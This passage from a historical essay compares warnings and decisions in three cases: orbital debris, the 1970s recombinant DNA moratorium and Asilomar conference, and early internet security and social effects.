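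½ × *N*² × *σ* × *v* ÷ *V*

The collision rate rises with the square of the number of objects. For 4,000 objects between 700 and 1,000 kilometres up, a shell of about 200 billion cubic kilometres, the formula gives one collision every eight years, assuming a target area of 10 square metres and a speed of 10 kilometres a second. With 8,000 objects, it gives one every two years.

Each collision makes fragments that can cause more collisions. Kessler and Cour-Palais concluded that a belt of debris could begin to form before 2000 and become a serious problem in the following century, even if people stopped adding to it. In July 1996 a piece of an old European rocket struck a French satellite in the first known accidental collision between two catalogued objects. In February 2009 a dead Russian satellite destroyed a working American one and left about 2,000 trackable pieces.

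The dilemma of control does not explain this delay very well. The physics was old, radar had been supplying data since 1961, and NASA already employed meteoroid specialists, who were best placed to do the calculation. But orbit seemed enormous, the agencies that would have funded the study were themselves leaving rocket stages there, and no rivalry between services created pressure for a quick answer. Gallagher and Steinbruner also observe that rulemaking for space stagnated in the later Cold War because few problems seemed urgent, which left governments poorly prepared when conditions changed.

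Once the analysis existed, engineers acted on the parts that were cheap to implement. By the early 1980s the makers of the American Delta rocket were burning off leftover fuel so that spent stages would not explode. Rules for satellites took much longer. In 2002 the main space agencies agreed on guidelines that called for satellites to leave low orbits within 25 years of ending their missions, and the United Nations endorsed a similar but looser set in 2007. Both sets are voluntary. In January 2007, before the UN endorsement, China destroyed one of its own satellites in a weapons test, producing more than 3,000 trackable fragments, and Russia conducted a similar test in 2021.

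The European Space Agency's *Space Environment Report 2025* counts about 40,000 tracked objects, of which roughly 11,000 are working satellites. It estimates that more than 1.2 million pieces of debris are larger than a centimetre, big enough to wreck a spacecraft. It also finds that, as Kessler and Cour-Palais warned, debris would keep increasing even without further launches, because break-ups add pieces faster than the atmosphere removes them.

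National regulators have gone further than the United Nations. Since September 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has required new satellites in low orbit to come down within five years of ending their missions, and in June 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would apply binding debris rules to companies selling space services in Europe, mostly from 2030. No treaty limits how much debris a country may create. In January 2026 SpaceX, which operated most of the world's working satellites, said it would lower about 4,400 of them to an altitude where dead ones fall sooner. The same month it asked the FCC for permission to launch up to a million more as orbiting data centres.

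### The four dates

The table uses Sputnik's launch as the starting point for both overflight and debris, because the launch set the precedent for overflight and began the practice of leaving dead hardware in orbit.

| Key decision | First warning | Start of organised analysis | Lead or lag | First action on the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites over foreign territory, October 1957 | October 1950 | October 1950 | Lead of 7 years | May 1955 |
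| Commitment to a Moon landing, May 1961 | December 1960, on cost and purpose | Late 1960 | Lead of about 6 months | Late 1960, when Eisenhower refused the money; Kennedy reversed this |
| First impact on the Moon, September 1959 | Late 1957 | 1958 | Lead of about 1 year | About 1959 |
| Return of lunar samples, July 1969 | By 1960 | July 1964 | Lead of 5 years | About 1966, with a quarantine that leaked |
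| National claims to the Moon, settled before July 1969 | 1952 | 1959 | Lead of 10 years | December 1961 |
| Starfish Prime, July 1962 | 1957 | 1958 | Lead of 4 years, with a wrong forecast | August 1963 |
| Debris left in orbit, from October 1957 | 1978 | 1978 | Lag of about 21 years | Early 1980s |

The figure for debris depends heavily on which decision the warning is measured against. The few thousand objects in orbit in 1978 were still a manageable number, and the steepest growth began in May 2019, when SpaceX launched the first large batch of its Starlink satellites. Kessler and Cour-Palais published their warning 41 years before that launch. The 21-year lag is the better measure of whether thinking came before the habit of leaving debris in orbit formed, but governments then had a published warning for 41 years without agreeing on binding rules.

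## Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1986: a pause before the experiments

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms and joining the pieces. They can put it into a living cell, usually a bacterium, which copies the added genes each time it divides.

Space agencies left debris in orbit for two decades before anyone published a full model of the danger, but in genetics a scientist objected to a worrying experiment before anyone had done it. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40 genes into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and described the plan in June 1971 on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object. Nobody knew whether SV40 could cause cancer in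 people, and if it could, gut bacteria might spread it. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Pollack later spoke of a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, during most of the controversy that followed.

Berg at first saw no real danger, but asked colleagues about it and had put off the experiment by the end of 1971. Mertz then found a quick way of joining almost any two pieces of DNA, and used it in 1972 to combine SV40 with bacterial DNA. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that when someone at a meeting that August asked Mertz whether she had put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, she said she had sterilised it instead.

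### From one experiment to a moratorium

In January 1973 Berg brought about 100 scientists to Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to discuss the safety of research on tumour viruses. They found no evidence that any of these viruses had caused cancer in people, including the millions who had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40. Francis Black of Yale suggested that even five or ten deaths among researchers might be acceptable given the lives that cancer research could save. When Berg later had his laboratory staff tested, nobody was ill, but everyone had antibodies to SV40, so the virus had been getting out of the test tubes.

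Mertz's method made the question more urgent. In the spring of 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used the method to join two plasmids, small rings of bacterial DNA, and grow the combination in *E. coli*. Boyer described the work that June at the Gordon Conference, a research meeting in New Hampshire. On the last morning the participants took about half an hour to discuss the hazards and vote to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study them. The meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, made the request in a letter that *Science* published in September.

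The academy turned to Berg, who met six other scientists for a day in April 1974. In July they asked researchers everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself. The group also asked the NIH to write safety rules and called for an international meeting. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, scientists had never before adopted a voluntary moratorium on experiments in a new field. Grace reports in *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) that everyone seems to have complied.

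The pause came before the experiments that most worried Berg's group, but after some others. By October 1973 Cohen, Boyer and John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had grown bacteria containing frog DNA.

### Matching containment to risk

About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975, with a few lawyers and 16 journalists. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, pressed for "biological containment", the use of bacteria and carrier DNA too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the third evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, frightened the audience by explaining how courts might hold them liable for injuries. The organisers spent that night drafting a statement. Only four or five people voted against it, among them James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Joshua Lederberg, who had warned about contaminating other planets.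 Lederberg feared that politicians would turn the recommendations into law.

The participants agreed to end the pause, with precautions. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) called for containment that matched the estimated risk as closely as possible. The rules would be strict at first and change as people learned more.

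| Estimated risk | When it applied | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards well understood and very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New organisms that seemed unlikely to cause more disease or disruption | Restricted entry, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes a fine spray |
| Moderate | A real chance of making something harmful | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air flowing inwards, weakened bacteria |
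| High | Possible severe harm to workers or the public | Airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

A few experiments were to wait because even the strictest level of containment seemed inadequate. They included work with DNA from highly dangerous microbes and with large cultures that made harmful products.

The NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories the NIH funded. The full guidelines followed in July 1976 and set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment. Researchers could partly substitute one kind for the other. To work with random fragments of primate DNA, for example, they needed either a P4 laboratory and bacteria at the middle level of biological containment, or a P3 laboratory and bacteria at the highest level.

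At the middle standard, no more than one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory or pass on its added DNA. If a millilitre of culture contains a billion bacteria, spilling it would release about ten survivors, and spilling ten litres would release about 100,000. This helps explain why the Asilomar scientists worried about scale. These figures depend on the weakened bacteria being as feeble as their designers believed, and Grace reports that they were hardier.

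### Did the pause buy knowledge?

The moratorium lasted about seven months, and researchers learned very little about the hazards in that time. The Asilomar statement acknowledges that scientists knew little about how well laboratory bacteria survived outside the lab, and nothing about whether bacteria carrying animal DNA could infect animals. It would have been hard to find out during a pause because, as Fredrickson points out, the experiments that seemed dangerous were the ones that would eventually show whether the danger was real.

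Two British scientists, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, had already presented some reassuring evidence at Asilomar. Their experiments suggested that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. But the debate moved too fast for people to absorb such findings properly. Specialists largely dismissed the fear that K-12 could become a dangerous gut microbe only in 1977, at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts. The same year, biologists discovered that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot edit out, so bacteria carrying natural animal genes would seldom make the animal's proteins.

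Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at the NIH directly tested one of the original fears, that bacteria carrying the complete DNA of a tumour virus could infect an animal with that virus. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice and can cause tumours in rodents, into weakened *E. coli* and gave the living bacteria to mice by mouth or injection. They then looked for signs of infection and compared the results with those from the virus itself and from its bare DNA.

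The bacteria did not infect the mice. A related study, *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979), found that injected viral DNA was about 10,000 to 100,000 times less infectious in mice than whole virus particles, and did not infect mice that ate it. Some recombinant DNA caused infections when the researchers purified and injected it, though it was much less infectious than the virus. The experiments made an epidemic of tumour-causing gut bacteria look very unlikely. But they tested only one virus, in mice and hamsters, and could not rule out other hazards, such as bacteria that made a harmful protein.

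The NIH had first substantially relaxed the rules in December 1978, a few months before the polyoma papers appeared. Officials may have known the results by then, but they also had the Falmouth findings, the discovery about animal genes and several years of experiments without a known disaster. They kept loosening the rules in the following years, and by 2015 the guidelines placed few limits on ordinary recombinant DNA research.

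The pause gave scientists time to agree on rules, and they learned about the risks after they went back to work under those rules. This was worthwhile, since the precautions were much less of a burden than a serious accident might have been. It is less clear that they would have been enough if the danger had been real. Grace imagines a microbe that could destroy civilisation escaping about once a month. Precautions that halved the chance of an outbreak would give the world roughly one extra month.

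### The subjects left out

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the 1975 conference by ruling out two subjects. He excluded the genetic modification of people because arguments about values and politics would get in the way of the technical discussion. He also excluded biological weapons. He thought recombinant DNA might be the most powerful technology yet for making them, but said the meeting was not designed to deal with that.

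A working group led by Richard Novick, a microbiologist who campaigned against biological weapons, had asked for a treaty banning genetically altered microbes for any military purpose. According to Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, the organisers left the request out of the draft statement because some participants saw it as a question of free inquiry. Berg offered a vaguer sentence about experiments that nobody should do with the containment then available. Matthew Meselson was not there, although he was an expert on the enzymes that cut DNA and had helped persuade President Richard Nixon to give up American biological weapons in 1969. Cobb found no sign that anyone had considered inviting him.

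The Biological Weapons Convention had opened for signature in 1972, and it came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). After the conference, an American arms control official told Baltimore that the convention also covered new biological weapons. In 1980 its members agreed that this included weapons made with recombinant DNA.

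None of this stopped the Soviet Union, which had begun FERMENT, a secret programme to use recombinant DNA in weapons, before the scientists met at Asilomar. At the end of the conference, a Soviet delegate told the audience that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. FERMENT kept growing after the convention came into force, even though the Soviet government had joined it. The convention provided for no inspections.

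A debate at Asilomar probably could not have changed this, because a government was prepared to break a treaty it had signed, though it might have made Western scientists and officials more suspicious. Opinions also differ on how much the new technique added to the danger. Cobb writes that the Soviet Union successfully applied it to weapons, while Grace, who interviewed Baltimore, concluded that it had not made biological warfare substantially more dangerous.

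Omitting commerce was more awkward, because some of the people involved already had a stake in it. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, naming Cohen and Boyer as the inventors. In January Morrow wrote to Berg and to Cohen and Boyer. He asked Cohen and Boyer how they could patent work that the NIH had mostly paid for. He insisted that their patent must not restrict other scientists' research. Berg knew of the application but feared that publicity would disrupt the discussion of safety. When Robert Helling, who had worked on the 1973 experiment, asked Cohen about the application at Asilomar, Cohen refused to discuss it.

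The Asilomar scientists warned that large-scale use in industry, medicine and farming might cause serious problems in the longer term, but they left those problems for later. Industry moved quickly. Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech in April 1976, three months before the NIH issued its full guidelines. The guidelines did not bind private companies, although Baltimore and Berg both say companies followed them.

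University laboratories were not always so careful. In early 1977 researchers in San Francisco who were racing to copy the rat gene for insulin used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. They discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the material until early March, and later destroyed it. Genentech instead built an artificial insulin gene from chemicals, and by September 1978 its bacteria were making human insulin. Yi describes the artificial gene as a way around the guidelines, but it also avoided the hazard behind the strictest rules, which was that natural animal DNA might contain hidden viruses.

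Congress considered several bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily banned some of the work and set up a review board of mostly non-scientists. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that local rules around Boston ended up helping the biotechnology industry operate there.

In June 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four, in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, that an inventor could patent a living bacterium. Ananda Chakrabarty, at General Electric, had altered the bacterium to break down crude oil, without using recombinant DNA. The majority held that fears about genetic research were a matter for Congress and the president. By then investors had put a great deal of money into the biotechnology industry.

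### Critics and defenders

The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky complained in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) that the conference had looked mainly at experiments its participants wanted to do, and had ignored commercial and other uses outside universities. The historian Susan Wright listened to the conference tapes and found that people repeatedly tried to add an outright ban on certain experiments, which Berg and Baltimore firmly opposed. Her *Molecular Politics* (1994) treats the later meetings on risk, including Falmouth, as part of a political effort to calm the controversy. This criticism has some force, because a finding that K-12 would not start an epidemic could easily be mistaken for a finding that the research was safe.

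Berg and Baltimore told Grace that the meeting had succeeded because they kept it to scientific questions. Berg also thought that inviting journalists had stopped it from looking like "a secretive meeting of scientists". In 1995 Berg and Singer defended the guidelines as strict at first but easier to relax than laws might have been.

The defence is convincing on laboratory safety. Three and a half days were barely enough for that subject, and a quarrel about eugenics or patents might well have prevented any agreement. But narrowing the agenda was reasonable only if somebody else would deal with the rest. Diplomats were working on weapons and ethicists on human modification, but nobody had a similar responsibility for commerce. Some of the people who might have raised it were also absent. The organisers considered Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but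 did not invite him. He wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who should control research.

Self-interest affected the narrower debate too. Berg, Watson and Singer noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were dangerous. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if they had threatened his own work.

Grace wrote her case study to see whether Asilomar was a good precedent for preparing for advanced AI. She found that the risks were new and hard to assess, and that learning about them by trial and error might have done too much harm. But eminent scientists took them seriously, and the experiments were already possible. She found no sign that anyone at Asilomar was preparing for dangers fifteen or more years away, and the dangers they prepared for proved "close to non-existent".

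Grace also found little earlier research on the problem, and Baltimore knew of nobody who had predicted the efficient new methods. Peter Lobban, a graduate student at Stanford, did show some foresight. In November 1969 he proposed joining genes from different organisms and using bacteria to make human hormones. He saw the benefits about two years before Pollack raised the alarm, but nobody became responsible for studying the risks as a result of his proposal.

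### The fiftieth anniversary

In February 2025 around 300 people met at Asilomar to mark the anniversary of the 1975 conference. The agenda included biological weapons, AI and the release of engineered organisms, according to the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*. An organiser of the sessions on release wrote in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that the thinking that came out of the 1975 conference had largely equated containment with safety. That approach is little help with a crop or microbe designed to live outdoors.

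Participants at the meeting published 27 statements, which they called "entreaties", rather than one set of rules. The subjects included AI and mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules (Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*). Each statement needed the names of at least 30 participants, about a tenth of those present, so publication did not mean that the whole meeting agreed. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports an open statement in which some campaigners and academics disputed the democratic legitimacy of any proposals the meeting made.

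### The four dates

For laboratory safety, the table uses the decision to resume the deferred experiments. The excluded subjects need separate rows because they had different deadlines.

| Key decision | First warning | Start of organised analysis | Lead or lag | First action on the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory safety: experiments resume, February 1975 | June 1971 | April 1974 | Lead of 10 months | July 1974 |
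| Weapons: Soviet programme begins, before February 1975 | About 1970 | 1975, for recombinant DNA | Lag of at least a few months | 1980, without stopping the programme |
| Human modification: first approved transfer of a gene into patients, 1989 | By 1969 | About 1970 | Lead of about 19 years | 1985, when the NIH published requirements for trials |
| Commercial use: Genentech's founding, April 1976 | About 1970 | About 1980 | Lag of about 4 years | 1986, when five federal agencies began coordinating their rules |

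If the key decision was Cohen and Boyer's first experiment in 1973, strategic thinking about laboratory safety came about a year late instead of early. Thinking about weapons came several years early, instead of late, if it began with the negotiators of the 1972 convention, who banned biological weapons however people made them.

For human modification, ethicists had begun regular work on genetics by about 1970, but the lead shrinks to about ten years if it is measured to 1980, when Martin Cline, an American doctor, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval. For commerce, organised analysis starts in the table with the work behind a 1981 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. If commerce is dated from the Chakrabarty ruling instead of Genentech's founding, it began at about the same time as that analysis.

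## The internet, 1964 to 2011: known security flaws and unforeseen social effects

In 1974 biologists could postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments because they could specify which ones. The engineers who built the internet never faced such a clear choice. They linked two computers in October 1969, and for the next quarter of a century other people kept adding networks, users and uses. Specialists had described the security problem before that first link, but very few people foresaw how public life would change once almost anyone could publish to everyone. Strategic thinking about security therefore has to be dated separately from strategic thinking about social effects.

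### Warnings about shared computers

Computers in the 1960s were so expensive that many people had to share each one, often through terminals in other buildings. Meanwhile, Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, was designing a communications network that could survive a nuclear attack. It would cut messages into small blocks, now called packets, and send each one by whatever route still worked. Baran published the design, which included encryption, in 1964 and devoted a whole volume to security. He thought that if a network's design could not safely be made public, the network was not secure enough to use.

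Baran's colleague Willis Ware studied the shared computers themselves. *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (Ware, 1967) lists the ways each part of such a system could leak information. An eavesdropper might tap the lines, an operator might replace the controlling program with a rigged copy, and a skilled user might alter the software without anyone noticing. Ware thought businesses faced an additional problem because the users of a commercial network might belong to many firms and answer to no common authority, whereas people who handle military secrets have orders to report any that reach them by mistake. He also predicted that networks would "inevitably go international" and asked whether a foreign government might someday set its professionals to work on them.

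In October 1967 the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) organised a task force on computer security, with Ware as chairman. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), concluded that existing technology could protect a closed system, in which vetted people used guarded terminals over protected lines, but not an open system, with unvetted users on ordinary lines. The members wanted the designers of future computers to install controls "before the fact".

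The analysis reached the person who most needed it, Lawrence Roberts, who ran ARPA's project to link its researchers' computers and sat on the task force's steering group and technical panel. But most other designers could not read the report, because the Defense Department classified it as Confidential, while admitting that everything in it could be found in a well-stocked technical library. Ware (2000), introducing an online copy, recalled that it stayed classified for nine years.

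An Air Force study, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), soon found that little had changed. It reported that the designers of commercial systems had assumed users would make mistakes but never attack. "Tiger teams" of testers had tried to break into these systems, and the study's panel knew of none that had failed. The panel saw little chance of making a system secure by retrofit. It also judged that Ware's report had not had the intended impact and might have done some harm, because a computer could meet all the report's criteria and still be insecure.

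### A network among colleagues

The ARPANET, as Roberts's network became known, had four sites at the end of 1969 and 37 by 1973. *In the Beginning, There Was Arpanet*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that even one of the engineers who built it, Severo Ornstein, had told his colleagues he could not see what anyone would want it for. Another, David Walden, thought that somebody would have been fired if anyone at one of the sites had misbehaved. The threat of being fired was reasonable security for a few dozen institutions that depended on the same sponsor.

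In January 1972, computer scientists at a seminar in Colorado debated whether messages should carry proof of who sent them. Peter Denning, who supported the idea, recalled in Xconomy's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* (2019) that most people there opposed this "caller ID" because they believed in a right to anonymity. Denning thinks it would have stopped many later attacks. It would have stopped fewer than he suggests, because intruders often attack from computers they have already taken over, and nobody had yet published a practical way to prove identity to strangers on a large network.

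In 1973 Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn worked out how to join the ARPANET to radio and satellite networks, and published the design in May 1974. According to DARPA (2025), as ARPA is now called, programmers at Stanford first implemented it in 1975. The design became two sets of rules, together called TCP/IP. The Internet Protocol (IP) gives each packet an address and moves it between networks, while the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) puts the packets back in order and resends any that get lost. Every computer on the ARPANET had to adopt TCP/IP in January 1983.

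David Clark, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), later explained the priorities in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (Clark, 1988). He ranked seven goals below the basic one of connecting existing networks. The most important was that communication should continue when parts of the network failed. Next came support for different services and kinds of network, management by many separate organisations, low cost and easy connection. Accountability, which meant keeping account of who used the network's resources, came last. It matters little to an army in wartime, and Clark expected a commercial designer to reverse the order.

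In comments added in 2013, Clark found it odd that his list never mentioned security. He had written about surviving failures without hinting that someone might cause them on purpose. In about 2008, when he drew up goals for a future internet, he put security first.

### Why encryption stayed at the edges

The designers had more than one reason to leave encryption out. In 1972, Roberts proposed work on network security to the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government. According to Whitfield Diffie, a cryptographer interviewed with Cerf in Freshfields' *Turing with Vint and Whit*, the two sides could not agree on secrecy because Roberts's office wanted open research and the NSA's research arm would do only classified work.

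The armed forces did get some protection. The historian Bradley Fidler told Xconomy that design work on an encryption system for defence and intelligence users began in 1973 and that the system was operating by 1976. The ARPA-sponsored device sat between a user's computer and the network and set a pattern of encrypting at the network's edges, according to research by Fidler and Quinn DuPont that Yost summarises in *Computer Security, Part 2*. Most civilian engineers did not consider eavesdropping their problem. According to the newsletter Keyed In, people worried much more about encrypting stored data than about encrypting data in transit.

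Cerf began working with the NSA on encrypting packets around 1975. Packets could arrive out of order, so the receiver needed a marker to show which part of the key to use. Distributing the keys was harder, because somebody had to deliver them physically. If every pair of users needs its own secret key, *n* users need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 keys. The 37 sites of 1973 would have needed 666 keys, which couriers could have managed. A million users would need about 500 billion. A central office could issue keys with far less work, but then everyone would have to trust that office.

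In 1976 Diffie and Martin Hellman described public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret over an open line. James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had a similar idea by 1969, but the agency kept it secret. Cerf saw at once that the method would matter, but he decided to wait because graduate students were doing most of the work on the internet and he did not want its security to depend on people distracted by exams. He expected to add encryption later.

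American export controls then discouraged companies from building strong encryption into products they sold abroad. The government loosened them only in the late 1990s. Landau (2014), in *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure*, dates the NSA's quiet work to improve the security of civilian networks from about the same time.

Diffie considers it lucky that Cerf lacked the tools for a secure network in the 1970s. He argues that a network that could keep people out would have kept out new companies, and that openness made the internet valuable. Encrypting messages does not by itself exclude anyone, but the NSA would probably also have insisted on approved identities and equipment, which might well have excluded people.

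### Why the flaws are hard to repair

The internet's designers included no check on where a packet came from or which addresses a network could reach. The sending computer writes the return address on a packet, and the machines that forward the packet normally read only the destination. Each network also announces which addresses it can reach to neighbouring networks, which pass the announcement on. Two engineers sketched the modern rules for these announcements on napkins in January 1989 and included no way to check whether an announcement was true.

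A false announcement therefore spreads just as a true one does. In February 2008 Pakistan's main telephone company tried to block YouTube within Pakistan by announcing a false route to it. Other networks accepted the announcement, and much of the world could not reach the site for about two hours.

To repair this, somebody must first keep a reliable record of who holds which addresses. The holders must then sign statements of which network may announce their addresses, and other networks must check announcements against these statements and reject false ones. This costs money, and most of the benefit goes to others. A route is protected only if its holder signs and the network receiving the announcement checks. If a tenth of networks sign and a tenth check, independently of one another, only 1 per cent of combinations are protected. If half do each, 25 per cent are. The first networks to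 act therefore pay the full cost for almost no benefit. They cannot insist on signatures either, because a network that rejected all unsigned routes would cut itself off from most of the internet.

In 1983 ARPA could order the whole network to make a change on a single day because it had only a few hundred computers and ARPA could disconnect any that refused. By early 1995 the internet had about five million computers in dozens of countries, and nobody had that power. In 2011 most of the regional registries that hand out addresses began certifying who holds them, but signed records did not cover half of all routes until 2024.

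The same lock-in affected internet addresses. Clark recalls that in the mid-1970s some designers proposed variable-length addresses, but others rejected them because routers, the machines that forward packets, were too slow to read them. The fixed length they chose allows about 4.3 billion addresses, and the central supply ran out in February 2011. Engineers had published a replacement in 1995, but very few networks had switched by then because it was not directly compatible with the old system.

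Cerf's plan to add encryption later worked much better, though slowly. A browser and a website can encrypt their traffic without help from the networks between them, whereas securing routing requires thousands of networks to cooperate. Some browsers and websites began encrypting in 1995, but most web pages were not delivered encrypted until about 2017, four decades after Diffie and Hellman's paper.

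CircleID (2019) describes the Secure Data Network System, a government project of the 1980s, as a "moon shot" to build a new, defensible internet just before TCP/IP spread around the world. According to CircleID, the project produced the forerunner of IPsec, now a common way of encrypting internet traffic. The project's standards survived as additions to the existing internet, which they were meant to replace.

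### Five official awakenings

Ware's warning reached a president sixteen years later, through a film. In June 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, whose writers had consulted Ware. In the film, a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. The historian Fred Kaplan writes in *Dark Territory* (2016) that Reagan asked the country's top general whether this could really happen, and was told a week later that the problem was much worse.

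In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers and telecommunications. It gave the NSA a leading role, even over some civilian systems. Many members of Congress did not want a spy agency in that role, and in the Computer Security Act of 1987 Congress made a civilian agency responsible for standards for civilian systems.

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It copied itself so often that machines became unusable. A rough but widely repeated estimate is that it struck 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet. *A Flaw In The Design* (Timberg, 2015) reports that Clark, whose paper on the design goals had appeared that August, was chairing a meeting of network engineers when the news came. Within weeks DARPA funded an emergency response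 centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The centre helped people deal with attacks but could not change the protocols.

In June 1997 the Pentagon let a team from the NSA attack its networks in an exercise called Eligible Receiver. Using only publicly available tools, the team got into important military systems within days. That October a presidential commission under Robert Marsh, a retired Air Force general, warned that electricity, banking and other essential services increasingly depended on vulnerable networks. President Bill Clinton responded in May 1998 with a directive on protecting them. Seven young hackers gave the Senate a similar warning the same month (Timberg, *A Disaster Foretold*, 2015).

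The fifth awakening followed the discovery in 2008 that foreign spies had got into the military's classified networks. Defence Secretary Robert Gates ordered the creation of US Cyber Command in June 2009. It began work in May 2010, forty-three years after Ware asked about foreign governments.

Officials acted after each shock, but mostly by setting up offices and plans to defend a network they could no longer redesign. Each time, they also learned something that Ware or Anderson had already written down.

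### Nye's comparison with nuclear strategy

Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who had worked on nuclear policy in government, compared thinking about conflict between states on computer networks with early nuclear strategy. Nye (2011), in *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?*, judged that the subject was chronologically where nuclear strategy had been in 1960, but conceptually closer to 1950. By his estimate, strategists had taken about fifteen years to make the progress that nuclear strategists had made in five.

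The comparison depends on the starting date. Nye counted from the mid-1990s, when the World Wide Web brought the general public online. Counting from 1969 would make the strategists look much slower. Nye compared the arrival of the web to the arrival of the hydrogen bomb because each greatly increased the scale of the danger and upset strategies designed for something smaller.

Nye expected governments to learn in jumps, mainly after crises. He also argued that companies have an economic reason to hide intrusions from customers and shareholders, so everyone else has poor data and spends too little on security. But analysts of computer attacks have plenty of small cases to study, whereas nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Nye cited the RAND analyst Martin Libicki's point that losing computer networks might return the economy to the 1990s, while a major nuclear war could return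 people to the Stone Age.

Nye dated the first government warnings about computer and internet vulnerability to 1991, twenty-one years after the Defense Science Board's report. That mistake makes officials seem unaware of a problem their own advisers had already described. Nye is more convincing on strategy between states, which RAND analysts began to discuss prominently only in 1993. Nye (2017) later warned in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* that analogies with nuclear deterrence are misleading, because nuclear deterrence aims to prevent every attack, which no government expects to do for computer networks.

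### What early writers expected of networked life

The strangest early forecast was a comic story, Murray Leinster's *A Logic Named Joe* (1946). In it, home terminals supply news, entertainment and answers to questions, until a faulty one starts helping people commit crimes. Diffie finds the story remarkable for anticipating both the web and the problem of computer security.

In 1968 two directors of ARPA's computing office, J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, predicted that people would form online communities based on shared interests instead of location, and would be happier for it. They worried mainly that some people would lack access. Taylor knew about hostile users because he had arranged the security task force the year before, but neither man considered how such users might affect online communities.

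Privacy received much earlier and better analysis than public debate did. Ware (1970), in *Computer Data Banks and Security Controls*, urged people to devise safeguards before collections of personal data spread out of control. He thought regulation might be necessary because a profit-seeking operator might not care how clients used the data. Ware (1974), in *Computer Privacy and Computer Security*, proposed a broad law for government files but preferred specific laws for private companies "as difficulties are discovered".

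That December Congress passed a Privacy Act that covered federal agencies. Waiting for problems to appear was sensible while the industry barely existed, but nobody was responsible for deciding when to stop waiting. By 2011 Congress had still not passed a general privacy law for businesses, and some of the world's largest companies depended on collecting personal data.

The social effects that became most controversial were harassment, political division and the spread of false information. In 1984 Sara Kiesler and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon reported an experiment in which students insulted one another more when making group decisions by computer than face to face. In 1996 the economists Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson described how political division might happen. If people can choose their contacts from the whole world, they may spend less time with anyone who thinks differently.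 Either paper could have prompted more research, but neither described the systems companies later built, which chose what billions of people saw and made the companies more money the longer people looked.

Cerf recalls that the internet's builders expected easier access to information to be beneficial. He still thinks it was, but sees misinformation as a side effect. Diffie attributes the change to the loss of editors. A writer who wanted a million readers once had to persuade a newspaper, whose staff checked facts and had reputations to protect.

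### Two decisions before social media

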